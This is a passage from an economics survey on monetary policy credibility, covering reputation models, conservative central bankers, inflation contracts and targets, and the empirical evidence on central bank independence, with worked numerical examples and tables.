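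The word "punishment" is also misleading, because households aren't trying to punish anyone. Each one just wants an accurate forecast. If everyone else will expect 2 per cent inflation after a broken promise, the bank will deliver 2 per cent, so that is the right forecast. But millions of people have to arrive at the same view of what counts as a breach and how long to remember it. Fischer could see how a single national trade union might choose a punishment, but not how a scattered public would. Rogoff wrote that these models "replace a cooperation problem with a coordination problem". He doubted that the government could solve the coordination problem by announcing a target, since people have little reason to listen to a government that gains from misleading them. He was also bothered that people in the model react as strongly to inflation a tenth of a point above the promise as to inflation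 of 50 per cent.

Chari and Kehoe (1990), in *Sustainable Plans*, made the theory more rigorous. In their model, one government faces many households, each of which assumes that its own choices are too small to influence policy. The government and the households base their decisions on the entire history of policy. A plan is sustainable if, after any history, the government wants to continue with it and households want to make the choices it specifies for them.

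Their application is the tax on capital. In the worst sustainable outcome, households save nothing because they expect the government to take everything, and a government that finds no savings loses nothing by threatening to take them. Chari and Kehoe proved that a plan can last if the government would always rather continue with it than take the largest immediate gain and live with that worst outcome for ever. In the earlier example of the machines, breaking a trusted promise gained each household 10, and the loss of trust cost it 30. If households build new machines every year, the promise lasts as long as

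30δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 10

or δ is at least 0.25. With enough patience, the best plan that a government could have bound itself to is sustainable without any binding. So are many worse plans, though, including the one in which nobody saves, and the theory doesn't say which of them a country will get.

### The last year in office

A central banker has no reason to protect a reputation in the final year of a game. If everybody knows that the banker will leave after eight years and doesn't care what follows, they expect discretionary inflation in the eighth year whatever happened before. Good behaviour in the seventh year then can't lower expected inflation in the eighth, so the banker inflates in the seventh as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Barro and Gordon avoided this by assuming that nobody knows the end date. A chance that the game will end still reduces the weight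 the banker gives to the future. With a δ of 0.9 and a 30 per cent chance each year that the game ends, the future counts for only 0.63 as much as the present, which is below the threshold of 0.67. Any promise whose hardest test comes last has the same weakness, and an AI developer's promise to pause might be one.

Rogoff thought truly known endings were rare. A central banker who cares about the country will also care whether the public trusts their successor, and people who have just seen one central banker break a promise will probably be warier of the next. Political parties also outlast their leaders. Rogoff describes a model by Alberto Alesina in which two parties with different views on inflation take turns in power. Both can keep to a compromise because if one broke it, the other would do the same when it next won an election.

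### When people don't know whom they are dealing with

Another solution to the problem of the last year is to assume that people don't know what kind of policymaker they face. Backus and Driffill (1984), in *Inflation and Reputation*, and Barro (1986), in *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, borrowed the idea from game theorists who had used it to study how firms scare off competitors. In Barro's version, some central bankers have bound themselves to zero inflation and others have not. The uncommitted ones want what the public wants, but they will create surprise inflation whenever they think it worthwhile. Reputation is now the probability the public assigns to the banker being committed, and one year of inflation reduces it to zero.

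Suppose the term is eight years, the public thinks at the start that 10 per cent of central bankers are committed, everyone discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, and discretionary inflation is 2 per cent. Barro's equations, combined with Barro and Gordon's formula, then give the figures below, which apply as long as no inflation has yet occurred.

| Year | Chance the banker is committed | Chance an uncommitted banker holds inflation at zero | Inflation people expect |
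|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 10% | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 10% | 56% | 0.80 |
| 6 | 17% | 46% | 0.90 |
| 7 | 30% | 35% | 0.90 |
| 8 | 55% | 0% | 0.90 |

For the first four years both types keep inflation at zero, so people learn nothing about which type they face. An uncommitted banker who inflated would give up several years of low expected inflation for one surprise. In the fifth year some uncommitted bankers inflate. Of 100 bankers, 10 are committed and about 50 of the other 90 still keep inflation at zero, so a banker with a record of zero inflation has a 10 in 60 chance, or 17 per cent, of being committed. In the eighth and last year, uncommitted bankers have no later expectations to protect, so they all inflate.

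In between, the uncommitted banker's behaviour has to be unpredictable. If people were sure the banker would inflate in year 7, zero inflation that year would prove the banker committed and expected inflation in year 8 would fall to zero, so the banker would do better to wait and surprise everyone then. If people were sure the banker would hold out in year 7, they would learn nothing from it and still expect high inflation in year 8, so the banker would do better to inflate early. Only a mixture of the two makes inflating and waiting equally attractive. Fischer found it hard to believe that a central bank would create inflation at random. Rogoff answered with a version in which breaking the promise hurts some bankers more than others. Each banker then has a definite date for giving in, but the public has to guess it because they don't know how much breaking the promise would hurt that banker.

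In the table, a committed banker holds inflation at zero for all eight years, but from year 5 people expect close to 1 per cent, so output is below normal in each of the last four years. Expected inflation doesn't fall as the banker's reputation improves, because an uncommitted banker would also be more and more likely to inflate. Barro called this "a puzzling finding". Forecasts can be too high year after year and still be rational, since people are allowing for a large burst of inflation that hasn't come. The country also does better if the banker turns out to be uncommitted, because it gets one surprise boom, although it benefits from having a larger share of committed bankers in the pool it draws from.

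A longer term helps. With the same 10 per cent of committed bankers and a term of 20 years, the uncommitted ones would imitate them for 16 years. But the results depend on what people believe at the start, which the model doesn't explain. They also depend on what makes a banker tough. Rogoff reports John Vickers's finding that a banker who simply dislikes inflation more than others do may begin by forcing prices down, even though this causes a recession. An uncommitted banker would be unwilling to cause the same recession, so people could tell at once which type they had.

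### When people can't see what the bank did

All these models assume the public can see whether the bank cheated. Matthew Canzoneri argued in 1985 that it often can't, using a model that Rogoff describes in detail. The bank decides how much money to create using its own forecast of how much people will want to hold. If the forecast is wrong, inflation can jump even though the bank aimed for zero. The public sees the inflation but not the forecast, so a bank that cheated could always claim it had made an honest mistake.

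People can deal with this by setting a limit. If inflation goes above it, they expect discretionary inflation for a while, whatever the bank's explanation. With the right limit, the bank does best to aim for zero inflation. But large forecasting errors occasionally push an honest bank over the limit, and a period of high inflation follows. Everyone knows that the bank didn't cheat, but if they excused the overshoot, the bank would cheat next time. Rogoff thought this an odd way for the public to behave, but the model does explain why a country with a well-behaved central bank might have occasional bouts of inflation.

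It also gives the bank a reason to use a tool that people can watch. Stokey compares a target for money growth, which the public can judge only from inflation afterwards, with a fixed exchange rate, which anyone can check daily. A fixed exchange rate may control inflation less precisely, because it brings in foreign inflation, but it avoids the accidental losses of trust.

Alex Cukierman and Allan Meltzer proposed that a central bank whose desire for surprise inflation changes over time gains from hiding how strong that desire is. In Rogoff's simplified version, the bank is equally likely to want inflation of zero or 2 per cent. If the public can tell which, it expects the right figure every time, and the bank's average loss is 1. If the public can't tell, it always expects 1 per cent, so inflation is higher than expected when the bank most values a surprise, and the average loss is zero.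 In a comment on a draft of Fischer's paper, Friedman suggested that central bankers mostly want to avoid accountability and gain public prestige, which would also give them a reason for secrecy.

### The Volcker disinflation

When Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in August 1979, the previous decade had given Americans little reason to believe promises of low inflation. The Fed tightened monetary policy sharply that October. On official figures, consumer prices rose 13.5 per cent in 1980 and 3.2 per cent in 1983. Unemployment reached 10.8 per cent at the end of 1982. If the natural rate was about 6 per cent, the extra unemployment from 1980 to 1984 was equivalent to a rate about 11.5 percentage points higher for one year. That is slightly more than one point for each point by which inflation fell.

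The Phillips curve in the earlier examples implies that the disinflation would have caused no recession if everybody had believed the Fed and adjusted their wages at once, so disbelief can explain the recession that followed. Backus and Driffill found that trying to lower inflation may cause a recession even if all prices are flexible, because people aren't sure that the government means it. But wages that employers and unions had agreed before the policy changed would also have caused a recession, however much people trusted Volcker, so the size of the recession doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

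Interest rates suggest that the Fed earned trust slowly. In 1984 the US government was still paying more than 12 per cent a year to borrow for ten years, although inflation was only about 4 per cent. Lenders apparently feared that inflation would return, though heavy government borrowing probably explains some of the gap. The public would behave like this if it were learning about the Fed from its actions, as in King and Lu's model.

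It is harder to say whether credibility reduced the jobs and output lost during the disinflation. The economist Frederic Mishkin argued that policy must be credible as well as firm to keep inflation from returning with the smallest loss of jobs and output. That is plausible, but the United States went through this only once, and nobody can observe how the same tightening would have gone if people had trusted the Fed more or less. The Fed probably had little credibility in 1979 and earned most of it by sticking to its policy through the recession, much as Vickers's tough banker does. If so, credibility did more to limit the losses from keeping inflation low afterwards than the losses from bringing it down.

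### Reputation in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can compare reputation and commitment directly, with the same payoffs under both. In *Central bank reputation, cheap talk and transparency as substitutes for commitment*, Duffy and Heinemann (2021) had people play a repeated version of Barro and Gordon's game to test whether a central bank that could lose its reputation would reach the same outcome as one that had bound itself. They found that reputation was "a poor substitute for commitment".

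This result supports Rogoff's objection. A high enough discount factor only makes a good outcome possible, and the players still have to settle on it rather than one of the other possible outcomes. Real central banks have the advantage of higher stakes and more time to build trust than people in a laboratory. But Rogoff warned in 1986 that it was too soon to treat reputation as a reason to do without legal limits on monetary policy, and the experiment gives no reason to think he was too cautious.

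## 1985 to 1997: handing monetary policy to an independent central bank

If people do not believe a government's promise of low inflation, it may be able to hand monetary policy to someone they will believe, which economists call delegation. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Such a banker creates less inflation, and people who know this expect less. But the same banker does too little in a recession.

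### The conservative banker in numbers

The earlier numerical example left recessions out. To bring them in, add a shock ε to output. Workers and firms cannot predict it when they agree wages, but the bank sees it before it acts:

y = π − πᵉ + ε

The shock averages zero and has a variance of 9, so a typical one moves output by about 3 per cent. Society's loss is still π² + 0.5(y − 4)², now averaged over good years and bad. The government appoints a banker who puts some other weight, b, on output in place of the 0.5. Taking expected inflation as given, this banker chooses

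π = b(πᵉ + 4 − ε) / (1 + b)

People expect the average of this, and the only expectation that turns out right on average is πᵉ = 4b. Inflation and output are then

π = 4b − bε/(1 + b)

y = ε/(1 + b)

The 4b is the inflation bias, and the rest of the first line is the banker's response to the shock. Putting both lines into society's loss and averaging gives

16b² + 9(b² + 0.5)/(1 + b)² + 8

| Arrangement | Weight on output | Loss from inflation bias | Loss from shocks | Loss no policy can remove | Total |
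|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 15 |
| Zero inflation every year | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 8 | 12.5 |
| Best conservative banker | 0.14 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 8 | 11.9 |
| Ideal conditional rule | 0.5, without the bias | 0 | 3 | 8 | 11 |

The ideal rule is π = −ε/3, which responds to shocks as discretion does but keeps inflation at zero on average. When a shock of −3 hits, a bank following this rule lets inflation rise by 1 point, and output falls by 2 per cent. The conservative banker allows only 0.4 points of extra inflation, and output falls by 2.6 per cent.

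The best weight on output lies between the extremes, and this doesn't depend on these particular numbers. A banker with society's own weight of 0.5 already responds to shocks as society would like, so a slightly more conservative one reduces the bias while doing almost no harm in recessions. A banker with a weight of zero creates no bias, but a slightly less strict one would create hardly any and do some good in recessions. Rogoff therefore concluded that the ideal banker puts a "large, but finite" weight on inflation. If the variance of the shocks were 36, the best weight on output would be 0.26. Above a variance of 24, even plain discretion would do better than zero inflation every year.

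Politicians will often be annoyed with such a banker. *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, a paper Rogoff presented in 1986, explains why Congress would reappoint the banker anyway. Once people have agreed their wages, Congress wants more inflation than the banker will create. But when it makes the next appointment, it is thinking about the wages people have yet to agree, and a conservative banker will keep those down. Rogoff also warned against appointing a banker who cared about nothing but prices, because a country preparing for war might need surprise inflation and such a banker would refuse to create it.

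Matthew Canzoneri objected that the public can never be certain what a central banker wants. Rogoff replied that people can judge candidates by their careers, their past statements and whether their friends are bankers, much as voters judge politicians. Such evidence seems good enough for the scheme to work roughly, but it will not let a government select a banker with a weight of 0.14 rather than 0.3.

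### Contracts and inflation targets

Rogoff's banker reduces average inflation by responding too weakly to shocks. Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, showed that a government could avoid this trade-off by appointing a banker who shares its aims and charging that banker a penalty proportional to inflation. In the example the right penalty is 4 for each percentage point, so the banker tries to minimize

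π² + 0.5(y − 4)² + 4π

With inflation and output at their normal levels, a little extra output is worth 4 per point to the bank, which tempts it to inflate. The penalty exactly cancels that gain. The banker now chooses π = (πᵉ − ε)/3, people expect zero inflation, and the result is the ideal rule, with a loss of 11. Because the penalty is the same for each point of inflation, it removes the steady temptation to inflate without changing how the banker responds to a shock. The penalty depends only on inflation, which everyone can see, so nobody has to check what the banker says about the shock.

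Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, found that an inflation target could do the same job. Suppose the government tells the bank to aim for inflation of −2 per cent. The bank then cares about (π + 2)² instead of π², and

(π + 2)² = π² + 4π + 4

which is Walsh's penalty plus a constant. The right target is the inflation rate society wants, minus the inflation bias. If society wanted 2 per cent, the target in the example would be zero.

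Strangely, this means that the bank overshoots its target by 2 points on average and everybody expects it to. Svensson accepted this and thought targets were much easier to put into practice than contracts. But governments that set targets normally expect the bank to hit them. If inflation averages 2 per cent under a 2 per cent target, something other than Svensson's mechanism must have removed the bias. The bank may never have wanted extra output, as Blinder argued, or it may fear what will happen to it if it misses the target.

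Targets and contracts also stop being equivalent when the government is unsure how much its appointed banker cares about inflation. If the banker cares twice as much as the government thought, a target of −2 per cent pulls average inflation down to about −0.8 per cent while people still expect zero, whereas Walsh's penalty keeps average inflation at zero. *Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty*, a Bank of England paper, finds that, in general, this uncertainty makes inflation vary considerably more under a target than under a contract.

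Rogoff's conservative banker could still be useful alongside contracts and inflation targets. Svensson found that if a shock to output lasts for more than one period, even a target that varies with conditions leaves inflation too variable, and that giving the target to a conservative banker corrects this. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, considered workers who learn something about the coming shock before they sign their wage contracts. The inflation bias then varies from year to year, and a conservative banker can help if the government cannot adjust the central banker's contract or target to every change.

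### How much freedom should the bank have?

Walsh's solution works only if the banker responds to rewards. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, asked what a government should do when it cannot use payments to influence the bank and the bank has private information about the economy. In their model, the bank shares society's goals but is always tempted to claim that conditions justify a stimulus.

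Canzoneri had guessed that the best arrangement would be complicated, with the bank's freedom depending on its past claims. Athey and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of economies, a limit on inflation is enough. The bank may choose any inflation rate up to the limit but may never exceed it.

In the running example, the best limit is lower when the temptation is stronger. Suppose the shocks are spread evenly between −5.2 and 5.2 per cent, which again gives a variance of about 9. When the bank wants output 4 per cent above normal, the best limit is roughly 0.3 per cent. The bank would like to exceed it in about four years out of five, so it has little freedom, and the average loss is 12.3, only slightly below the 12.5 from zero inflation every year. If the bank wanted output only 1 per cent above normal, the best limit would be 1.3 per cent, and it would constrain the bank in only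 one year out of four. If the bank wanted output more than about 5.2 per cent above normal, it should have no discretion.

A bank with no special knowledge should have none either, because the government could then write the best response into a rule. Athey and colleagues used this to challenge people who think both that central banks know little that others don't and that they should have a lot of freedom. They asked why legislators leave central banks so much more room than they leave environmental regulators. (They had no quarrel with opt-outs for rare emergencies.)

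Their proof assumes that this year's shock doesn't help predict next year's. Clayton and Schaab (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Inflation Targets*, dropped that assumption. When shocks last, firms learn about the future from the bank's reports, and the bank would like them to expect low inflation because that helps output today. Their solution lets the bank change its target one period ahead and penalizes it in proportion to any inflation above the target. The target equals the inflation the government expects, given the bank's reports. A bank that lowers expectations through its reports therefore also lowers its target and faces larger penalties later. In their model, these penalties exactly offset the gain from lower expectations, so the bank reports honestly.

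The length of that period matters, since a bank that could change its target at short notice would have discretion again. Clayton and Schaab calculate that nearly all the promises worth making reach no more than five years ahead, which fits the Bank of Canada's practice of reviewing its target every five years. Their result still depends on somebody imposing the penalty. They suggest that in practice, legislative hearings, damage to the banker's reputation and the risk of losing the job serve as that penalty.

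### McCallum's objections

In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995), the American economist Bennett McCallum argued that central banks did not need these devices, and that the devices would not work even if they were needed.

In *How Should Central Banks Reduce Inflation?*, a commentary on a paper by Mervyn King, then at the Bank of England, McCallum explained why central banks can do without contracts. King, like Blinder, assumed that central bankers don't want unemployment below the natural rate. McCallum found this unrealistic, because he thought the Fed would gladly have unemployment of 4 to 4.5 per cent instead of 5.5 to 6 if no inflation followed. But he argued that a thoughtful central banker knows it is futile to try to surprise people regularly, and so acts as though surprises were impossible while still responding to shocks. In the example, this banker follows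 π = −ε/3 without a contract, and society's loss is 11.

If he is right, Rogoff's trade-off between low inflation and a good response to recessions disappears. McCallum pointed out that researchers had looked for a related trade-off between steady inflation and steady growth and had not found one. Like Romer and Romer, he blamed the inflation of the 1970s on central bankers' mistaken beliefs about monetary policy. From the start of 1974 until late 1980, the Fed kept its interest rate at least 3 percentage points below the rate given by a well-known formula from the economist John Taylor.

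McCallum's argument shows that an inflation bias is not inevitable, but it is less reassuring about any particular bank. A bank that people trust can still reduce its loss by 2.67 with a single inflation surprise, and the fact that regular surprises don't work is no reason to forgo one. To forgo it, the banker must also care about later years. The argument then becomes much the same as Barro and Gordon's argument about reputation, which also requires the banker to be patient.

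His other objection is that a contract only moves the problem to the government, which has to enforce it. Once people have agreed their wages expecting the bank to face a penalty of 4 per point, the government in the example would gain 2.67 by cancelling the penalty, the same amount it would have gained by breaking its own promise.

Rogoff had considered this possibility in 1986, when he discussed the view that a central bank is "a mere veil" for the government. He took it seriously but thought that legislatures move slowly. Committee hearings and debates take time, and since surprise inflation helps debtors and hurts creditors, somebody will usually want to delay the change. Even a bank whose powers Congress can revoke is useful if revoking them takes longer than the surprise would last. *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* (Rotondi, 2000) quotes a similar reply that Torsten Persson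 and Guido Tabellini gave McCallum in 1997. They argued that there only has to be a deterrent to changing the institution "within the time horizon of existing nominal contracts", and that a loss of reputation could be part of that deterrent.

Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, put that expense into the model. The government announces a penalty, people agree their wages, and the government may then change the penalty at a cost that rises with the square of the change. Using φ for the weight of this cost, the formulas that Rotondi gives for Jensen's model imply, with the numbers of the running example,

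π = 2 / (1 + 2.25φ)

If φ is 0, inflation is the usual 2 per cent. If φ is 1, the government announces a penalty of 4.6 per point, people foresee that it will cut the penalty to 2.8, and inflation is 0.6 per cent. If φ is 4, inflation is 0.2 per cent, and it reaches zero only if φ is infinite.

Jensen's other result is a stronger argument against delegation. It applies when the government also relies on its reputation and people distrust it for one period after it breaks a promise. With delegation and a φ of 1, the government can keep inflation at zero only if its discount factor is at least 0.87, compared with 0.67 without delegation. The cost of changing the penalty keeps inflation fairly low even after people stop trusting the government, so losing their trust does less harm and the government has less reason to keep its word.

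Other economists reached more favourable conclusions by changing the set-up. Rotondi let the central banker build a reputation separate from the government's, and found that high costs could be enough even if they were not prohibitive. *Delegation of Monetary Policy* shows that well-chosen announcements and penalties can keep inflation at zero even under governments too impatient to achieve this directly. But Bilbiie (2006) agreed with McCallum, and proved in two standard models that the best form of delegation itself requires commitment.

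Whether the government changes the penalty depends partly on how much it loses from even a small change. In Jensen's model that loss is almost zero, so the government always makes a small change. But if any change caused a fixed loss of 3, a government that could gain only 2.67 would leave the penalty alone, and inflation would be zero. (Rotondi mentions earlier work by Susanne Lohmann that includes such a fixed loss.) Publicly amending a central bank law probably causes a large fixed loss, but privately pressuring the governor or choosing a more compliant successor probably doesn't. Maurice Obstfeld and Rogoff raised a related worry, that a government could secretly compensate a banker for the penalty.

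McCallum (2010), in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*, defends independence with an argument that doesn't depend on time inconsistency. Easier money raises output within two or three months, whereas inflation follows after a year or two. An impatient policymaker will therefore inflate too much, while a central bank that politicians cannot easily pressure can take a longer view.

### Three central bank laws

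Legislators acted before this debate was settled. New Zealand passed its law six years before Walsh published his paper. Legislators also had concerns besides time inconsistency. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect* names the political business cycle, in which governments stimulate the economy before elections, as one of the main reasons for independence. Forder (2022), in *The fallacies of central bank independence*, describes the change as an "extraordinarily rapid global revolution" that was practically complete by the time Britain passed the Bank of England Act in 1998.

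The table compares three of the designs as they stood at the start.

| | New Zealand (1989 Act) | Euro area (Maastricht Treaty, 1992) | United Kingdom (announced 1997, 1998 Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | The Act requires price stability; the finance minister and the governor agree a numerical target | The treaty requires price stability; the European Central Bank (ECB) defines it | The Act requires price stability; the Treasury defines it at least once a year |
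| Who decides interest rates | The governor | The ECB's Governing Council | A committee of nine |
| Who may override | The government, by a public order lasting up to a year | Nobody | The Treasury, in extreme economic circumstances, for up to three months and with Parliament's approval after 28 days |
| Grounds for dismissal | Include inadequate performance in meeting the target | Serious misconduct or unfitness for office, as judged by the EU's Court of Justice | Long absence, bankruptcy or unfitness for office |
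| What the bank publishes | The target agreement, and a policy statement at least every six months | Reports at least every quarter | Minutes with each member's vote, and a quarterly inflation report |

Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, judged that New Zealand's system came closest to a performance contract, though he added that nothing had really tested it yet. The resemblance is loose, because a governor who misses the target may lose the job but does not face a penalty that rises with each extra point of inflation. A target range backed by the threat of dismissal works more like the limit that Athey and colleagues recommend, with freedom inside the range and a heavy penalty outside it.

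New Zealand also shows what McCallum meant by relocation. The first agreement, in March 1990, required inflation of 0 to 2 per cent by the end of 1992. After the 1990 election, the new government and the governor moved the deadline back by a year. After the 1996 election, the government and the governor widened the range to 0 to 3 per cent. But because these changes were public, people could allow for them the next time they agreed wages. Requiring the government to announce any change therefore removes part of the temptation.

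The British law relies on the same kind of openness. The chancellor still has the power that worried McCallum, because the Treasury can change the target every year, but it has to publish the new one. The first target was 2.5 per cent, and if inflation missed it by more than 1 point in either direction, the governor had to write the chancellor an open letter explaining why. Economists often say this arrangement gives the central bank independence in choosing its means but not its goals.

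The euro area went furthest in making central bank independence hard to reverse. Every member state must ratify any amendment to the treaty, members of the ECB's Executive Board serve single eight-year terms, and governments may not give the bank instructions or borrow from it directly. This arrangement easily meets Persson and Tabellini's condition. The danger, as Rogoff pointed out, is that a bank may be too conservative and nobody will be able to correct it. In 1998 the ECB chose to define price stability as inflation below 2 per cent, and it did not adopt a symmetric 2 per cent target until 2021. Walsh had complained in 1995 that the Europeans were concentrating on political independence and giving too little thought to accountability and the bank's incentives.

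A sufficiently determined government can repeal or ignore any of these provisions. Wood (2006), in *Independent Central Banks*, compares the 1998 Act with an 1833 act and argues that central banks become independent when governments no longer need them. Britain had stopped relying on the Bank of England to pay for wars before 1833, and by 1998 politicians no longer believed that the Bank could lower unemployment by allowing higher inflation. If Wood is right, a government that again needs its central bank to finance a war or a large debt will be much more tempted to take back control.

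## 1990 to 2026: how independent central banks have performed

By the late 1990s, enough countries had independent central banks for economists to compare their inflation with that of other countries. Countries whose laws protect the central bank tend to have lower inflation, but it is much harder to show that the laws are the reason. Some of the most informative cases are those where a government tried to take back control of the central bank.

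### Scoring a central bank's independence

Grilli, Masciandaro and Tabellini (1991), in *Political and Monetary Institutions and Public Financial Policies in the Industrial Countries*, scored the central bank laws of 18 rich countries on a checklist of about 15 features. Some features concern political independence, such as whether the governor serves more than five years and whether the government must approve monetary policy. Others concern what they called economic independence, mainly whether the government can borrow from the central bank automatically, cheaply or without limit.

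*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) covered 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. It scored 16 legal provisions from 0 to 1 and took a weighted average. A governor's term of more than eight years scores 1, a term of five years 0.5, and a term of under four years 0. Limits on lending to the government carry half the total weight, so a bank with a secure governor, full control of interest rates and price stability as its only goal would score 0.5 if the treasury could borrow from it freely.

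A law may be a poor guide to how a government behaves, so Cukierman and colleagues also counted how often governors changed. Argentina averaged 0.93 changes a year, or a new governor about every 13 months. If the rate is much above 0.25, the typical governor doesn't outlast the politicians who appointed them. But turnover is an imperfect measure too. A governor may last for decades by doing whatever the finance minister wants. Governors also lose their jobs when inflation is high, so if turnover and inflation are linked, either could be causing the other.

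The choice of independence measure affects the results. Japan had fairly low inflation under a law that let the finance ministry give orders to the central bank. Cukierman and colleagues ranked the Bank of Japan among the least independent in the rich world, but it falls in the middle on other indices.

### The early correlations

Grilli and colleagues found lower inflation where central banks were more independent, most clearly in the 1970s, when inflation differed most between countries. In the best-known comparison, *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alesina and Summers averaged Grilli and colleagues' independence scores with an older set and compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. The table shows eight of these countries.

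| Country | Independence (4 is highest) | Average inflation, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 1 | 7.6 |
| Spain | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 6.7 |
| Belgium | 2 | 4.1 |
| Japan | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| United States | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Switzerland | 4 | 3.2 |
| Germany | 4 | 3.0 |

Across all 16 countries, the correlation between independence and inflation is about −0.84, and each extra point of independence goes with inflation about 1.6 percentage points lower. Without Germany and Switzerland, the correlation is still about −0.75. But only three countries score above 2.5, and Belgium and Britain had very different inflation despite having the same score.

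Alesina and Summers found no relationship between independence and unemployment, growth or the variability of growth, so low inflation seemed to have no drawback. This fits poorly with the theory of the conservative banker, who keeps inflation down partly by doing less about recessions. Alesina and Roberta Gatti later suggested that independence also removes the booms and slumps that governments cause around elections, which could hide the effect of doing less about recessions.

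Cukierman and colleagues found no clear relationship between central banks' legal independence scores and inflation in developing countries, though they did find one between governor turnover and inflation. The literature review in *Jawboning the Fed* (2026) calls the correlation between legal independence and inflation robust across advanced and developing economies, which fits some of the later research better than the early studies.

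### Are the laws the cause?

Campillo and Miron (1997), in *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?*, compared inflation in 62 countries from 1973 to 1994. Once they allowed for other differences between the countries, central bank independence explained very little of the variation in inflation. Countries that imported more had lower inflation, and those with greater political instability or larger government debts tended to have higher inflation.

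This weakens the case for central bank laws, but not necessarily for the theory of time inconsistency. The economist David Romer argued in 1993 that surprise inflation is less attractive in an open economy, because the currency falls and imports become more expensive. If so, openness lowers inflation by reducing the temptation that independence is supposed to guard against. The debt result also fits the theory, since a government with large debts gains more from inflating them away.

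In *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), Adam Posen argued that low inflation needs political defenders. In some countries, he proposed, the financial sector dislikes inflation and has enough influence to resist it. In his account, those countries make their central banks independent and also have low inflation, so the two are correlated without one causing the other. When he controlled for a measure of financial opposition to inflation, independence no longer helped to predict inflation. Other economists doubted that his measure, which used features such as the structure of banking and the party system, captured that opposition very well.

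Public attitudes to inflation may matter as well. Bernd Hayo found in European opinion surveys that people in low-inflation countries became concerned more readily when prices rose. Germany is the usual example, since many Germans lost their savings in the hyperinflation of 1923. But people may also dislike inflation because a good central bank has accustomed them to stable prices, so surveys alone can't show whether the dislike or the stable prices came first.

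If independence makes promises believable, an independent bank should also reduce inflation with less unemployment. Posen tested this in *Central Bank Independence and Disinflationary Credibility* (1998) with 17 rich countries and found that disinflation did no less economic damage where central banks were more independent. This seems a more serious problem for the theory than the debate over average inflation, because independence is supposed to work by changing what people expect, and here it apparently didn't. One possible reply is that independent banks started with lower inflation, and workers and firms sign longer contracts when inflation is low, which would make inflation slower and more painful to reduce.

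Klomp and de Haan published two papers in 2010 that seem to disagree. *Inflation and Central Bank Independence* combined the results of 59 studies and found signs of publication bias, meaning that researchers or journals had favoured results in which independence lowered inflation. An effect remained after correcting for this bias. *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Revisited* used data from more than 100 countries between 1980 and 2005, let the effect differ by country, and found no significant effect in most of them. The two papers are compatible if independence has helped a lot in some countries and little in others. In that case, the average effect is a poor guide to what a new independence law would do in any particular country.

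### Larger samples and a surprise in London

Later researchers had many more reforms to study. Garriga (2016), in *Central Bank Independence in the World*, coded the laws of 182 countries from 1970 to 2012. Romelli's index now covers 155 countries up to 2023 and records 370 reforms. Such data let economists compare the same country before and after a reform, which removes the influence of any national trait that stays constant, such as a public dislike of inflation.

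*More Effective than We Thought* (Garriga and Rodriguez, 2020) used data on 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation, particularly in more democratic countries. A study by Jácome and Pienknagura at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) found the same in 17 Latin American countries over about a century. The IMF is not neutral, because it has long urged countries to make their central banks independent, but Garriga and Rodriguez reached a similar conclusion independently of the IMF.

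Comparing a country with itself before and after reform can still mislead, because governments choose when to reform. Romelli (2022), in *The Political Economy of Reforms in Central Bank Design*, found that reforms were more likely when neighbouring countries had reformed, when a country joined a currency union, or when it was borrowing from the IMF. These outside pressures make it less likely that domestic opposition to inflation explains every reform. But IMF loans usually come with demands to cut the budget deficit, which can also lower inflation.

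*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson, Querubín and colleagues, 2008) offers a good explanation for the mixed results. It found that reform reduced inflation mainly in countries where politicians faced moderate limits on their power. Reform had less to fix where the limits were already strong, because policy was better to begin with, and politicians could ignore the new law where the limits were very weak. Some governments that could no longer use the central bank increased public spending instead.

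On 6 May 1997, five days after an election, Britain's new Labour government announced that the Bank of England would set interest rates. Few investors expected this so soon, which made the reform close to an experiment for economists. Spiegel (1998), in *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Expectations*, compared the yields of ordinary British government bonds with those of bonds whose payments rise with inflation. The gap between the two reflects the inflation that investors expect, and it fell by roughly half a percentage point after the announcement.

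Posen's argument doesn't explain the fall in expected inflation, because the public's dislike of inflation could not have changed much overnight. But investors could also have learned something about the new government from the announcement, and that government might have fought inflation just as hard without the reform. The chancellor also raised interest rates by a quarter of a point that day. Investors expected lower inflation after the announcement, but their reaction doesn't show how much of the change came from the reform.

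### Presidents and the Federal Reserve

The law protecting the Fed changed little between the 1950s and 2025, but presidents varied widely in how hard they pushed for lower interest rates. In *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) used archival records to count personal interactions between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Many of these interactions had nothing to do with pressure. Drechsel explained for EconoFact that a president may just want to hear the chair's view of the economy during a recession.

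Drechsel therefore used Richard Nixon's conduct before the 1972 election in a statistical model to separate political pressure from other reasons for contact with the Fed and estimate how the economy responds to it. In late 1971 Nixon had about 17 interactions a quarter with Fed officials while pressing Arthur Burns for easier money. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, Drechsel reported that pressure involving ten extra interactions in a quarter lowers interest rates by about 1 percentage point after a few quarters and raises prices by about 5 per cent after four years.

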